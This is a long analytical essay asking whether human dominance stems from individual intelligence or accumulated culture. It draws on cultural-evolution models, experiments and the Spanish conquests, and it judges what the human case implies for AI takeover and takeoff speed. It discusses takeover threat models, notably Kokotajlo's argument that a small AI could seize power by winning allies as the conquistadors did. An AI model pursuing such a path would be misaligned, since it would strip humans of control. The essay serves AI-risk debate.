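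Later work has shifted towards contact between groups. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* (2023) simulated central African foragers over the past 120,000 years. Larger populations tended to have more complex culture, and this correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.47 when camps were quicker to adopt ideas from far away. In the same year, *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* still described the link between population and toolkits as "highly debated", with findings on both sides. In 2025, *The archaeology of climate change* criticised research on cumulative culture for concentrating on social and mental processes and neglecting usable measures of how artefacts change.

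### Changing group size in the laboratory

Experiments avoid many of these problems because researchers can decide how many people learn from one another. In 2013 Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game. They showed every group how to make a simple arrowhead and a fishing net, which was harder to make but earned more. The small groups were much more likely to fall back on the arrowhead and permanently lose the ability to make the net. These groups were far smaller than any society, but going from 2 people to 16 has the same effect in Henrich's formula as going from 500 to 4,000.

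Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) set up chains of ten "generations" in which participants learned from either one or five members of the generation before. In one experiment, beginners used image-editing software to recreate a picture. The chains in which each learner had five people to learn from got steadily better, while those with one didn't improve. Another experiment started with people trained to tie difficult knots, and the chains with only one person to learn from lost the skill faster. This supports Baldini's point about circles of acquaintances, because the experiments varied how many people each learner could watch.

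Henrich and colleagues wrote in 2016 that experiments had consistently favoured large groups, with one exception that they attributed to the difficulty of the task. The 2019 paper that reported the doubts about Tasmania later found that larger groups did worse. Its participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Planes flew further over the generations when people had one predecessor to copy, but not when they had two or four. The larger groups produced more varied planes, including better ones to copy, but participants may have been unable to keep so many designs in mind. People working alone improved about as much as the chains with one predecessor, so a defender could say that paper planes are too simple to need a group. But in Henrich's model a larger group always does better, even at easy tasks.

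Bell (2015) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, among women in Tonga who were learning a new weaving technique. Their skills followed a Gumbel distribution, as Henrich had assumed. Bell also estimated α and β, and Henrich and colleagues say the results make losses quite plausible when the teachers aren't skilled enough. Tongans had lost this technique once before, after European contact, and began to work it out again from a tattered piece of weaving from a museum.

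More connection isn't always better. Derex and Boyd (2016) compared groups of equal size on a task with many possible lines of improvement. Some groups were fully connected, so everyone could see what everyone else was doing, while others were split into small subgroups with limited contact. Players in the fully connected groups soon copied whoever was ahead and ended up working on similar solutions. The subgroups pursued different lines of improvement, later combined what they had found, and reached complex solutions that no fully connected group did.

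Simulations help to explain this. In *Cultural selection shapes network structure* (2019), better connected populations became more skilled at a few things but knew fewer things overall. The change came suddenly, when each person had about five contacts on average. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models populations that invent separately and occasionally exchange migrants, whose ideas can be combined with local ones. Small increases in population then produce disproportionately large increases in the number of techniques, because every new technique can combine with many old ones. In Henrich's formula, by contrast, each extra person adds less than the one before. The formula follows a single skill, so it may underestimate how much large populations gain from combining many skills.

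### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) brought these results together in their theory of the collective brain. They argue that innovations come mostly from lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas, and that all three depend on how people share what they know. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists three inputs that determine how quickly a population innovates:

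- *Sociality* is the size of the population and how well its members are connected. It determines how many people each person can learn from.
- *Transmission fidelity* is how accurately people copy one another. Teaching and writing both increase it.
- *Cultural trait diversity* is how much people's ideas and techniques differ, and so how much there is to choose from and combine.

These three inputs correspond roughly to N, α and β in Henrich's model, although β measures only how differently people copy a single skill. The theory adds that each input can hurt innovation as well as help it. Closely connected people can all end up copying the same solution, as they did in Derex and Boyd's experiment. Very accurate copying produces fewer useful mistakes. Diversity may offer the largest gains, but people who don't share a language or basic assumptions find it harder to learn from each other. So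 the theory doesn't predict that the largest or best connected population will always innovate fastest.

Some evidence that larger groups build up know-how faster comes from modern societies. Henrich and colleagues note that larger cities produce more patents, although inventive people also move to large cities. They also cite a study of Polynesian languages in which larger populations gained new words faster and smaller ones lost words faster. This evidence is less open to the objection that people make more tools when food is scarce, because a hard environment gives people less reason to change their basic vocabulary than to change their tools.

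The comparison with a brain can mislead, though. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* says that innovations require a particular innovator "no more than our thoughts require a specific neuron". It is reasonable to say that someone else would usually have made the discovery, but it doesn't follow that individuals are unimportant. In Henrich's model, everyone copies the most skilled person, and the harder skill survives only because about one learner in 8,000 surpasses her. Henrich mostly attributes such improvements to lucky errors and occasional experiments, but the formula would be the same if they came from unusually good reasoning. Evidence that group size matters therefore can't show how much of a population's progress depends on its members' intelligence.

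## Whether intelligence and culture are rival causes

Whether intelligence or culture explains a difference in power depends on which groups one compares, although people usually treat the two as rival explanations and count evidence for one against the other. If two groups have the same kind of brain, brains can't explain why one is stronger.

| Comparison | Brains | Stock of know-how | What explains the difference in power |
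|---|---|---|---|
| A human and a chimpanzee | Very different | Very different | The brain, because it makes the know-how possible |
| Humans 100,000 years ago and today | Much alike | Very different | Know-how |
| Spaniards and the Aztecs or Incas | Alike | Different in weapons and experience | Know-how, together with disease and local allies |
| Members of one society | Slightly different | Largely shared | Mostly position, ambition and luck, with some help from intelligence |

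### Apes, early humans and people today

One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* claims that humans and chimpanzees have nearly the same individual intelligence and differ only in how well they imitate. Even if so, a difference in the ability to imitate would still be a difference between their brains. The apes Gua, Nim and Kanzi had people to learn from every day and absorbed only a fraction of what a child does. Another commenter argues conversely that a human raised by chimpanzees would have much less influence over the world. Human power therefore depends on both a human brain and something for that brain to learn.

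The writer David Chapman, whom another commenter quotes, says that greater innate intelligence almost certainly did not cause the growth in human power since the industrial revolution. He seems right, and *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) even cites evidence that human brains have shrunk over the past 10,000 to 20,000 years, although human bodies shrank too. Chapman probably exaggerates when he adds that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, since people had fire and spears long before they had farms.

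Someone who attributes human dominance to intelligence could object that the shape of the brain was still changing 100,000 years ago. Starting the comparison 30,000 years ago avoids this objection and still leaves nearly all of the growth in human power to explain.

People with similar brains can have different abilities. Someone who can read and do arithmetic on paper can solve problems that an equally gifted person could not have solved before writing was invented. In many countries, average IQ scores rose by roughly three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. Culture gives people answers and also makes them better at finding new ones, so even intelligence in the narrow sense comes partly from other people.

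### Cortés and Pizarro

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. There is no good evidence that the Spaniards were born more intelligent than the people they conquered.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, uses these conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. He is responding to people who think an AI that started in one laboratory with little money would need godlike technology to take over, because it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. The conquistadors had no such technology. They mostly fought with swords, and their guns took two minutes to reload. Kokotajlo says that from their equipment he would have expected them to beat a force about ten times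 their size, but they defeated empires that he estimates were about 10,000 times their size.

He thinks the simple model fails because conquest is largely diplomatic. A conqueror has to persuade people to obey him instead of his rivals, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. Kokotajlo estimates that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. Many came from Tlaxcala, which was an enemy of the Aztecs and had fought the Spaniards before joining them. A commenter on the talk replies that the peoples of Mexico were already hostile to one another and sought out allies for their own reasons. Tlaxcala received better treatment than others after the conquest. The 500 Spaniards joined a conflict between Mexican states, helped one side win and then took most of the gains, so it is misleading to picture them overcoming an empire of millions by themselves.

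Disease also helped the Spaniards. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of Tenochtitlan's population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac, before the final siege. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed an earlier emperor, and his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession when Pizarro arrived. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo predicted that further reading would lead him to think disease mattered in Peru mainly because it reduced the number of native troops and started the civil war. That would still be a big effect, and neither intelligence nor culture accounts for it, because the Spaniards' resistance to smallpox came from earlier exposure rather than knowledge.

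Kokotajlo's third case avoids this problem. Between 1506 and 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured important ports around the Indian Ocean, where people had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. This suggests that a small force can make large gains without an epidemic. But the Portuguese took ports and sea routes, not whole inland empires, so the case doesn't show that Cortés or Pizarro would have succeeded without an epidemic.

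The Spaniards' better weapons were an advantage, though not an overwhelming one. Many Spaniards gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and the Aztecs came close to wiping them out more than once. Kokotajlo suggests that experience also mattered, since the Spaniards had met many unfamiliar peoples and the Incas had not. Pizarro could also copy what Cortés had done a decade earlier, including taking the emperor hostage. Much of what looks like intelligence here was know-how that earlier expeditions had built up.

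If know-how made the difference, the losing side should have been able to catch up by learning. Some peoples did, without needing any change in their brains. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback and kept most of their territory out of Spanish hands for more than two centuries. Japan was far behind the Western powers in military technology when American warships arrived in 1853, but it defeated Russia in 1905.

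Kokotajlo's precedents show that a small group can gain power over a much larger one without first being stronger than everyone else combined. They are weaker evidence for a decisive strategic advantage. He says that perhaps six to twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar, so the famous cases are famous partly because they were lucky. The conquerors were also far from having complete control. They ruled through local elites for years, and according to a commenter the last native rebellion in Mexico ended only in 1933.

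### Do the smartest people rule?

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on social media that the main fallacy in the debate about AI and existential risk was equating intelligence with dominance. He argued that even among humans the smartest don't dominate the others, and that political and business leaders often have staff smarter than they are.

Research on cognitive ability mostly supports his observation. In a 2007 meta-analysis of studies that followed people over time, Tarmo Strenze found a correlation of only about 0.2 between intelligence test scores and later income, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in income. Timothy Judge and colleagues estimated in 2004 that intelligence correlates with leadership at 0.27, even after correcting for measurement error and for samples that covered too narrow a range of people.

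Sweden has especially good data, because for decades the military tested the cognitive ability of almost every young man. Renée Adams and colleagues reported in 2018 that the median chief executive of a large Swedish company scored in the top 17%. Very few of the men who scored that high run large companies. Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues found in 2023 that average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off. The best-paid 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

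LeCun is right that the smartest people don't rule, but wrong if he means that intelligence and power are unrelated. Nor does his point show that intelligence was unimportant in making humans dominant over other species. People differ little in intelligence compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees, so the effect of intelligence on power is hard to see among people alone. Similarly, height does little to explain which professional basketball players score most, although hardly anyone of average height becomes a professional.

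People in one society also share most of their know-how. A clever citizen can read the same books as a president but can't command the army, because soldiers obey whoever holds the office. Such laws and institutions keep the cleverest person in a country from taking control of it. Chimpanzees have no institution that could restrain humans in this way.

### Why nobody can divide the credit

The effects of intelligence and culture are closer to multiplying than to adding, because know-how is of little use to an animal that can't absorb it, and a human brain achieves little without know-how. So the dispute can't be settled by giving each cause a share, for example 30% to intelligence and 70% to culture.

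Suppose that a group's power equals its members' intelligence times its stock of know-how. Chimpanzees score 1 on both, so their power is 1. Humans score 3 for intelligence and 1,000 for know-how, so their power is 3,000. These numbers are invented, but the problem they illustrate is general. The total gain is 2,999, and the share that intelligence gets depends on which factor one changes first:

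| Order of change | Gain from intelligence | Gain from know-how | Intelligence's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence first | 2 | 2,997 | Less than 0.1% |
| Know-how first | 2,000 | 999 | 67% |

Both calculations are correct, and the numbers give no reason to prefer either. But know-how could not have come first, because no chimpanzee population could hold a human stock of it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives intelligence a share of about 14%, but this treats each factor as if it could change while the other stayed fixed.

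A field's area can't be divided into a part due to its length and a part due to its width. But if two fields are equally wide, the longer one is larger entirely because of its length. Similarly, early humans and people today have nearly the same brains, so know-how can explain nearly all the difference between them, even though neither group would have had any know-how without a human brain.

### A small change that starts accumulation

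Multiplying individual intelligence by the stock of know-how still understates the effect a change in individuals could have, because it treats that stock as fixed. In Henrich's skill-loss formula, a change in how individuals learn can determine whether know-how grows at all.

In the formula, average skill changes by −α + β(0.577 + ln N) per generation, where N is the number of learners, α is the loss in copying and β is the variation between copies. If N = 100, α = 7 and β = 1, the change is −7 + 5.18, so skill falls by about 1.8 per generation until the technique is lost. Raising β to 2 makes the change −7 + 10.36, so skill rises by about 3.4 per generation.

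| β | Change in skill per generation | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 | About 616 |
| 1.3 | −0.26 | About 122 |
| 1.4 | +0.26 | About 83 |
| 2 | +3.4 | About 19 |

These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured α or β for early humans or for apes. But they show that a modest change in individuals can be enough, since skill falls over time at β = 1.3 and rises at β = 1.4, an increase of less than 8%. Two populations whose members seemed almost identical could therefore end up with completely different technologies after enough generations. More accurate copying can have the same effect. With β = 1, lowering α from 7 to 5 makes skill rise.

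Learners who try many things at random could raise β as much as clever ones, so β is not a measure of intelligence. The formula also does not show whether human ancestors crossed the threshold by reasoning better, copying better or living in larger groups.

Even so, the example shows that the two readings conflict less than they seem to. A fairly small difference in brains could have started the accumulation of know-how, as the intelligence reading suggests, while nearly all of the power came from that know-how.

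### How brains and culture could drive each other

In the threshold example, individuals change first and know-how follows. The cultural brain hypothesis adds that know-how also changes individuals. It holds that brains grew because larger ones could store and manage more useful knowledge, whether worked out alone or learned from others. Once a group knows a lot, natural selection favours brains that are better at learning from other members. Those brains let the group accumulate more knowledge, which makes still larger brains worthwhile.

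Muthukrishna and colleagues tested the idea with a simulation. They started with 50 groups of ten individuals that knew nothing and learned only by themselves. Each individual inherited four traits from its parent, with occasional mutations:

- the size of its brain
- how often it learned from others
- how often it learned from adults other than its parent
- how good it was at picking out the most knowledgeable adults

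In the simulation, an individual's brain size determined how much it could learn alone. It could also learn by copying another individual, and how much it learned that way depended on how much the other knew and how accurately the learner copied. No individual could know more than its brain could hold. Larger brains made early death more likely, but knowledge reduced the risk. The team ran the simulation for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years at human generation lengths.

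Under most conditions, members of the simulated species continued to learn mainly on their own. A few species developed cumulative culture, which the team defined as an individual with an average brain having less than a 0.1% chance of working out alone as much as the average member of its group knew. Species that started without social learning developed cumulative culture only if copying was almost perfect. For species that started as social learners, copying accuracy above 85% was enough under a wide range of conditions. This could help explain why many animals learn from each other but few accumulate much know-how.

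In the model, copying had trouble spreading when individuals were very good at learning alone. If they were bad at it, there was little worth copying, and even the species that took up copying had smaller brains and less knowledge. Muthukrishna and colleagues conclude that a species needs smart ancestors, perhaps about as innovative as chimpanzees, before it can come to depend on culture. When copying first spread, brains shrank for a time because copiers could use knowledge without working it out themselves. Brains grew again once most of the population were copiers.

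The simulation shows that brains and culture could have driven each other, but not that they did. The team assumed that larger brains hold more knowledge and that knowledge helps animals survive. They also set the accuracy of copying by hand, although it presumably evolved as well. The comparison with real animals is encouraging but not decisive. Among simulated species that relied mainly on social learning, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates.

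Other theories can explain large brains. Gavrilets and Vose (2006), in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, modelled an arms race in which social rivals developed cleverer and cleverer strategies. They found that this arms race could produce significant cognitive abilities within 10,000 to 20,000 generations. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* argues that such theories are compatible with a cultural explanation. Any skill could drive brain-culture coevolution if it is mentally demanding, has to be copied accurately and helps its owner reproduce. Outwitting rivals may be one such skill.

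A more recent model by González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, also gives culture a role, but a less direct one. In the model, brains grew to human size when individuals had to solve more problems alone against their environment and when further learning kept benefiting those who were already skilled. Accumulated culture could explain why learning kept being useful, because it gives skilled people more to learn, although the model doesn't represent culture explicitly. Cooperation reduced brain size because individuals could rely on their partners' skills.

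In this model, natural selection never directly favoured large brains, which were a by-product of selection for fertility. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call this answer relatively uncertain, with good reason. The model matches the adult brain and body sizes of six human species, but they chose some of its settings to produce that match. The modelled brain of *Homo habilis* also swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before reaching the right size.

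None of these models establishes how the human brain evolved. But if culture did help to enlarge it, the comparison with chimpanzees supports the view that intelligence explains human dominance less strongly than it seems to.

### Which versions of premise 2 survive

Premise 2 is false if it means that a human-level brain is enough by itself to give humans control over other animals. The deaths of Franklin's men and the long delay before the great extinctions show that it is not enough.

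Power does not generally follow individual intelligence. People today are far more powerful than people 30,000 years ago without having better brains, and the Spaniards defeated the Aztecs without being more intelligent. Within a society, intelligence has only a modest effect on who is in charge.

Human brains, unlike chimpanzee brains, can absorb and extend a large stock of know-how, which is part of the reason humans control chimpanzees. A difference in individual cognition was therefore necessary for human dominance, but not sufficient. This doesn't show whether the crucial ability was reasoning or learning from others.

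The best-supported version is that human populations know more and coordinate better than populations of any other animal, which explains why they have power over gorillas and why that power has grown since farming began. But premise 3 then has to be about populations too, so AI systems would have to exceed what human populations can know and do together.

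## Whether the step from apes to humans can happen again

Premise 4 is that the relation between cognition and control that holds between humans and other animals will also hold between AI and humans. This generalises from a single case. Even if human cognition was necessary for human dominance, a more capable mind might not gain control, because humans' rise may have depended on conditions that no longer exist.

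### What one case can show

Suppose a sceptic gives a 20% chance to the claim that superior cognition usually brings control and an 80% chance to the claim that it seldom does. Suppose also that a species with human cognition had a 90% chance of becoming dominant if the first claim is true and a 30% chance if the second is. Human dominance is then three times as likely under the first claim, so it raises the sceptic's odds for that claim from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%.

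With these illustrative numbers, one case doubles the sceptic's confidence in the general claim but still leaves it more likely false than true. A second independent case would raise the probability to about 69%, so it matters that the Neanderthals' disappearance, a possible second case, is such poor evidence about intelligence.

The calculation assumes that the sceptic could have found humans not to be dominant. Perhaps only a dominant species has the numbers, leisure and writing to discuss why it is dominant. If so, anyone who asks the question will find their own species dominant, whether cognition usually brings control or seldom does. Similarly, a survey of passengers on a plane will find that none of them missed the flight, however bad the traffic was. Human dominance then gives the sceptic no reason to change the 20% estimate.

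*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines this selection effect in a related argument, that engineers should be able to create human-level intelligence because blind evolution did. Even if evolution produced such intelligence on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the intelligent beings on that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, so they couldn't infer from their own existence how likely this was.

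The conclusion depends on a disputed choice between two principles. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their "reference class", the group they count themselves among. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should take their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss in which God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, someone who knows only this should think heads and tails equally likely. If they also accept the Self-Indication Assumption, they should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads.

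The sceptic's belief stays at 20% only under the Self-Sampling Assumption with a reference class made up almost entirely of members of dominant species. The table shows how the belief changes under other assumptions, in a hypothetical universe containing 100 species with human-like cognition. Of these, 90 become dominant if cognition usually brings control, and 30 if it seldom does.

| Assumption about observers | How many times likelier the observation is if cognition usually brings control | Belief afterwards |
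|---|---|---|
| No selection effect | 3 | 43% |
| Self-sampling, counting only members of dominant species | 1 | 20% |
| Self-sampling, counting members of all 100 species, all equally numerous | 3 | 43% |
| Self-sampling, counting members of all 100 species, where dominant species are 1,000 times as numerous | 1.002 | 20% |
| Self-indication | 3 | 43% |

Arguably, the count should include all observers, not only members of dominant species, since people 200,000 years ago could presumably have wondered about their place among the animals long before they controlled any. Including everyone makes little difference if dominance makes a species far more numerous, as it did for humans, because nearly all observers then belong to dominant species.

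The Self-Indication Assumption restores the full increase, but it has an implication that is hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who uses it should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, even if the other evidence made it a trillion trillion times more probable that it is. They consider the choice between the principles unsettled.

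Evidence from species outside the human line avoids most of this problem, because human observers would exist whatever those species were like. Shulman and Bostrom use it to show that complex learning has evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have memory, communicate visually and use tools. Shulman notes in a set of slides that getting from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to human intelligence could still have been a hard step.

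The evidence from other species is less favourable to premise 4, though. Elephants and crows haven't taken control of their less intelligent neighbours, and humans would be here to notice if they had. So human dominance is the only case that supports a general link between cognition and control, and observer selection may have biased it.

### Far, fast or in control

Counting cases settles little, so most of the debate is about how humans became dominant and whether the same causes would operate in AI. Writers often treat three separate questions as one: whether AI can far exceed human abilities, whether it would do so suddenly, and whether it would then gain control.

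The human case has little bearing on how far AI could go. The human brain evolved under limits on energy and size that don't apply to computers, and nothing suggests that human ability is near the maximum in most fields. Chess programs, for example, surpassed the best human players long ago.

The main dispute is about how suddenly AI could surpass humans. In AI research, a "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from modest abilities to transforming the world. People who expect a fast takeoff often argue that humans became far more capable than other apes in a short time by evolutionary standards, so AI may also advance quickly. Several critics accept that AI could become far more capable than humans but deny that the human case shows this would happen abruptly.

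### Gains that can happen only once

The writer Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading because the differences that matter are "zero-to-one" gains. Humans acquired a symbolic language that can express complex concepts and began to improve on the technology of earlier generations. Chimpanzees have no physics, and humans can already predict the motions of the planets very accurately. An AI could improve these predictions, but it couldn't repeat the step from having no physics to having some. Likewise, humans went from using only the energy in their food to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, and an AI could only increase the amount.

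Vinding infers that humans could understand an advanced AI much better than chimpanzees understand humans. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish can't understand people mainly because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought. Hanson adds that people already have sciences of mind that apply to many possible minds. The technologist Ramez Naam also argues that even a computer built around a star would obey the laws of physics, so people can already calculate some of its limits.

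Vinding is right that the first invention of language can't be repeated. But a difference in degree can also give one group control over another. The Aztecs had language and cumulative technology when the Spaniards arrived and still lost their empire, although disease and the Spaniards' local allies contributed a lot. Understanding an opponent isn't enough to stop it either, since a chess player can follow every move of a game and still lose.

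There may also be zero-to-one gains that nobody has thought of. Before language existed, no ape could have listed it among the things apes lacked. Some differences between AI and humans already look like candidates for such gains, such as the ability to copy a trained mind with everything it has learned.

A better reason for optimism is that people, who already have language, can learn from a stronger rival, as Japan did after 1853. Chimpanzees have never been able to catch up with humans by studying them. People may not be able to learn from AI systems fast enough, but the possibility makes their position different from that of chimpanzees.

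Vinding also objects to intelligence scales that put a chimpanzee at 60, a "village idiot" at 90 and Einstein at 100, with AI hundreds of points higher. He tests this kind of scale against chess, where players have Elo ratings that predict how they will score against each other. A beginner's rating is about 300, and the human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible machine would be around 3600. On these figures, Carlsen is much closer to the best possible machine than to a beginner. Computers also took more than four decades, and a millionfold increase in computing power, to get from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997.

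The estimate of 3600 may be too low. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in May on its list for fast games. In a March update, it rated a newer version at 4103 in Fischer Random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. But Elo ratings measure strength relative to a particular group of opponents, and these programs play one another, not Carlsen. CCRL advises readers to check other rating lists before judging a program's relative strength. So a rating of 3792 on its list doesn't disprove an estimate of 3600 on the human scale, but it is a good reason not to rely on that estimate.

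Even if we put Stockfish's rating of 3792 on Carlsen's scale, the gap between them is 910 points, while the gap between Carlsen and a beginner is over 2,500. Vinding's claim that the human range is wide therefore still holds. But the smaller gap is enough to decide almost every game. Vinding says a player 700 points weaker would score only about 1.5%, and at 910 points the figure is about 0.5%. Losing also does less damage in chess than in a struggle for power, because the loser starts the next game with a full set of pieces.

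Vinding mainly concludes that a sudden takeoff by one local AI system is unlikely, and he says his argument doesn't justify complacency. The history of computer chess somewhat supports his conclusion, since programs stayed within the range of human skill for decades. It also shows that slow progress can end with humans losing nearly every game.

### What evolution was selecting for

The best-known argument about suddenness comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who debated it at length with Yudkowsky in writing in 2021. Scott Alexander summarises their dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

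In Alexander's account, Yudkowsky argues from the number of neurons in primates, which roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase changed the world little, while the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. Yudkowsky thinks increases in the size of AI systems could be similar, with many bringing modest improvements and one changing everything. Alexander adds a comparison that he calls forced. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years of separate human evolution correspond to about one year.

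Christiano expects a more gradual takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so even his gradual takeoff would be far faster than current growth. He gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Christiano answers the comparison with chimpanzees as follows:

1. Natural selection among chimpanzees and their ancestors favoured whatever helped individuals reproduce. It did not specifically favour making technology, doing science or accumulating culture.
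2. A trait can change very quickly when selection starts to favour it, because easy improvements may have been available all along.
3. At some point human ancestors began to benefit from these abilities, and they improved quickly.
4. AI developers select for usefulness throughout, so they should find the easy improvements as they go, and usefulness should grow more smoothly.

Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to create a sales department. When it does create one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. An ordinary company wouldn't go years without making such an easy improvement.

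Christiano adds that natural selection can't look ahead to what will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching others even if the group gains a lot. This part of the argument applies whether the crucial ability was reasoning or copying. The wiki entry *Changing selection pressures argument* allows for either, listing scientific ability, cultural accumulation "or some other factor that explains human dominance".

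In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo examines the argument by asking whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether AI developers will continually pursue every simple change that makes their systems much more useful. He puts the probabilities at 50% and 30% respectively, but stresses that these numbers are rough.

Evolution did turn an ape into a human, but Ngo's first question is whether a relatively short period of selection for culture would have been enough to do it. He considers three explanations for why other species have so little culture.

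| Explanation | Ngo's probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced cultural skills aren't very useful until a species' general and social skills are near the human level | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly |
| Natural selection didn't directly favour them | 45% | Progress could be smooth if developers select for usefulness, as Christiano argues |
| They are too complex to evolve without near-human general and social skills | 15% | Some abilities could appear quickly once others are in place |

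The first explanation relies partly on how much copying accuracy matters. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill will be copied an average of nine times before a copy fails. With a 95% chance, the average is 19. A small improvement in each learner's accuracy roughly doubles how long the skill lasts, much as a small change in Henrich's formula can start or stop accumulation.

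The explanation that best supports Christiano's view is the most likely of the three, but Ngo finds it odd that early culture never developed in chimpanzees if it would have been so useful to them. One possible reason is that language needs listeners who trust what they hear, so an individual might gain little from being the first to use it. But other kinds of cooperation faced similar obstacles and evolved anyway, often by starting among relatives.

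Developers may also miss simple improvements for a long time. Ngo's example is that AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the networks' limitations. He doubts that people who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

Christiano could reply that other technologies rarely make sudden jumps, even though engineers in every field overlook good ideas. Ngo thinks AI may differ because computing power keeps growing while an idea goes unnoticed. If new ideas and computing power can substitute for each other, the extra computing power smooths out progress between discoveries. If ideas make computing power more effective, a late discovery produces a larger jump because it applies to more computing power.

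Ngo also worries that developers may be unable to select for exactly what they want. They can train a system on tasks that are easy to measure, then hope that the abilities carry over to other work. GPT-3, an early large language model, was a recent example when Ngo wrote. If developers mostly select for convenient substitutes, their position is more like evolution's than Christiano supposes.

If Christiano's argument needs a yes to both of Ngo's questions and the answers are independent, it has only a 15% chance of working by Ngo's numbers. Ngo himself draws a weaker conclusion. He calls the argument "a plausible consideration, but far from fully convincing", and he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. His caution seems sensible, because the questions are vague and the answers probably aren't independent. If Christiano's argument did fail, that would remove one reason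 for ignoring the human case, but it wouldn't prove that takeoff will be fast.

Yudkowsky replied in the debate that chimpanzees are of little use because they can't master enough different subjects, whereas the human brain, which evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, turned out to be good enough for building nuclear plants. He accepted that progress might look different when developers deliberately aim for general ability, but he didn't think this made gradual progress the most likely outcome. He expected a fast takeoff mainly because AI could improve AI, a reason that doesn't depend on the comparison with apes. Christiano convinced Alexander not to give that comparison too much weight, but Alexander notes that Yudkowsky still uses it.

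Still, the hand axes are a problem for Christiano's argument. Natural selection never favoured nuclear engineering. People became able to do it as a by-product of other abilities, and AI systems could likewise acquire important abilities that their developers weren't aiming for.

*Takeoff speeds, the chimps analogy, and the Cultural Intelligence Hypothesis* starts from the culture reading and reaches a conclusion close to Christiano's. The essay relies partly on Herrmann's tests, in which small children clearly outdid chimpanzees only on social tasks. It argues that chimpanzees were trapped because they had little culture to learn, and so little pressure to evolve the skills for learning it. Once human ancestors escaped this trap, brains and culture could begin to reinforce each other.

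Language models were never in the same trap, because they had a huge stock of human writing from the internet to learn from at the start. Training rewarded even weak models for making better use of it. The essay therefore predicts that their abilities will improve fairly steadily, although it acknowledges that a model's ability to use what it reads could still improve suddenly.

This is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the human transition exactly. But the essay also assumes that the available stock of knowledge will stay roughly constant only until AI systems contribute a significant part of it. After that, better systems could produce more knowledge, which could help train still better systems. According to the essay, the same kind of feedback made human progress so fast.

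### Learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but most of this learning disappears when they die, and natural selection can preserve only small changes in their genes. Culture let humans pass on some of what they had learned.

Pope uses rough numbers to show why this made such a difference. If a brain updates what it knows twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that evolution makes. Even if only 1/10,000 of this learning reached the next generation, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

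According to Pope, AI developers can't expect a comparable gain. They put most of their computing power into training a few large models and save the result, rather than training billions of systems, deleting everything the systems have learned and keeping only a slight change in design. Developers often train a new model from scratch, but they usually use far more computing power than they used for the previous one, so keeping all the old learning would help much less than culture helped humans.

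Pope was responding to people who predict a "sharp left turn", in which AI abilities suddenly improve across many fields while methods for keeping AI under control stop working. He thinks the human case is no evidence for this, because its cause is absent from AI development. He thinks a fast takeoff could still happen for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research or collecting their own training data, but expects a smaller jump than the one culture gave humans.

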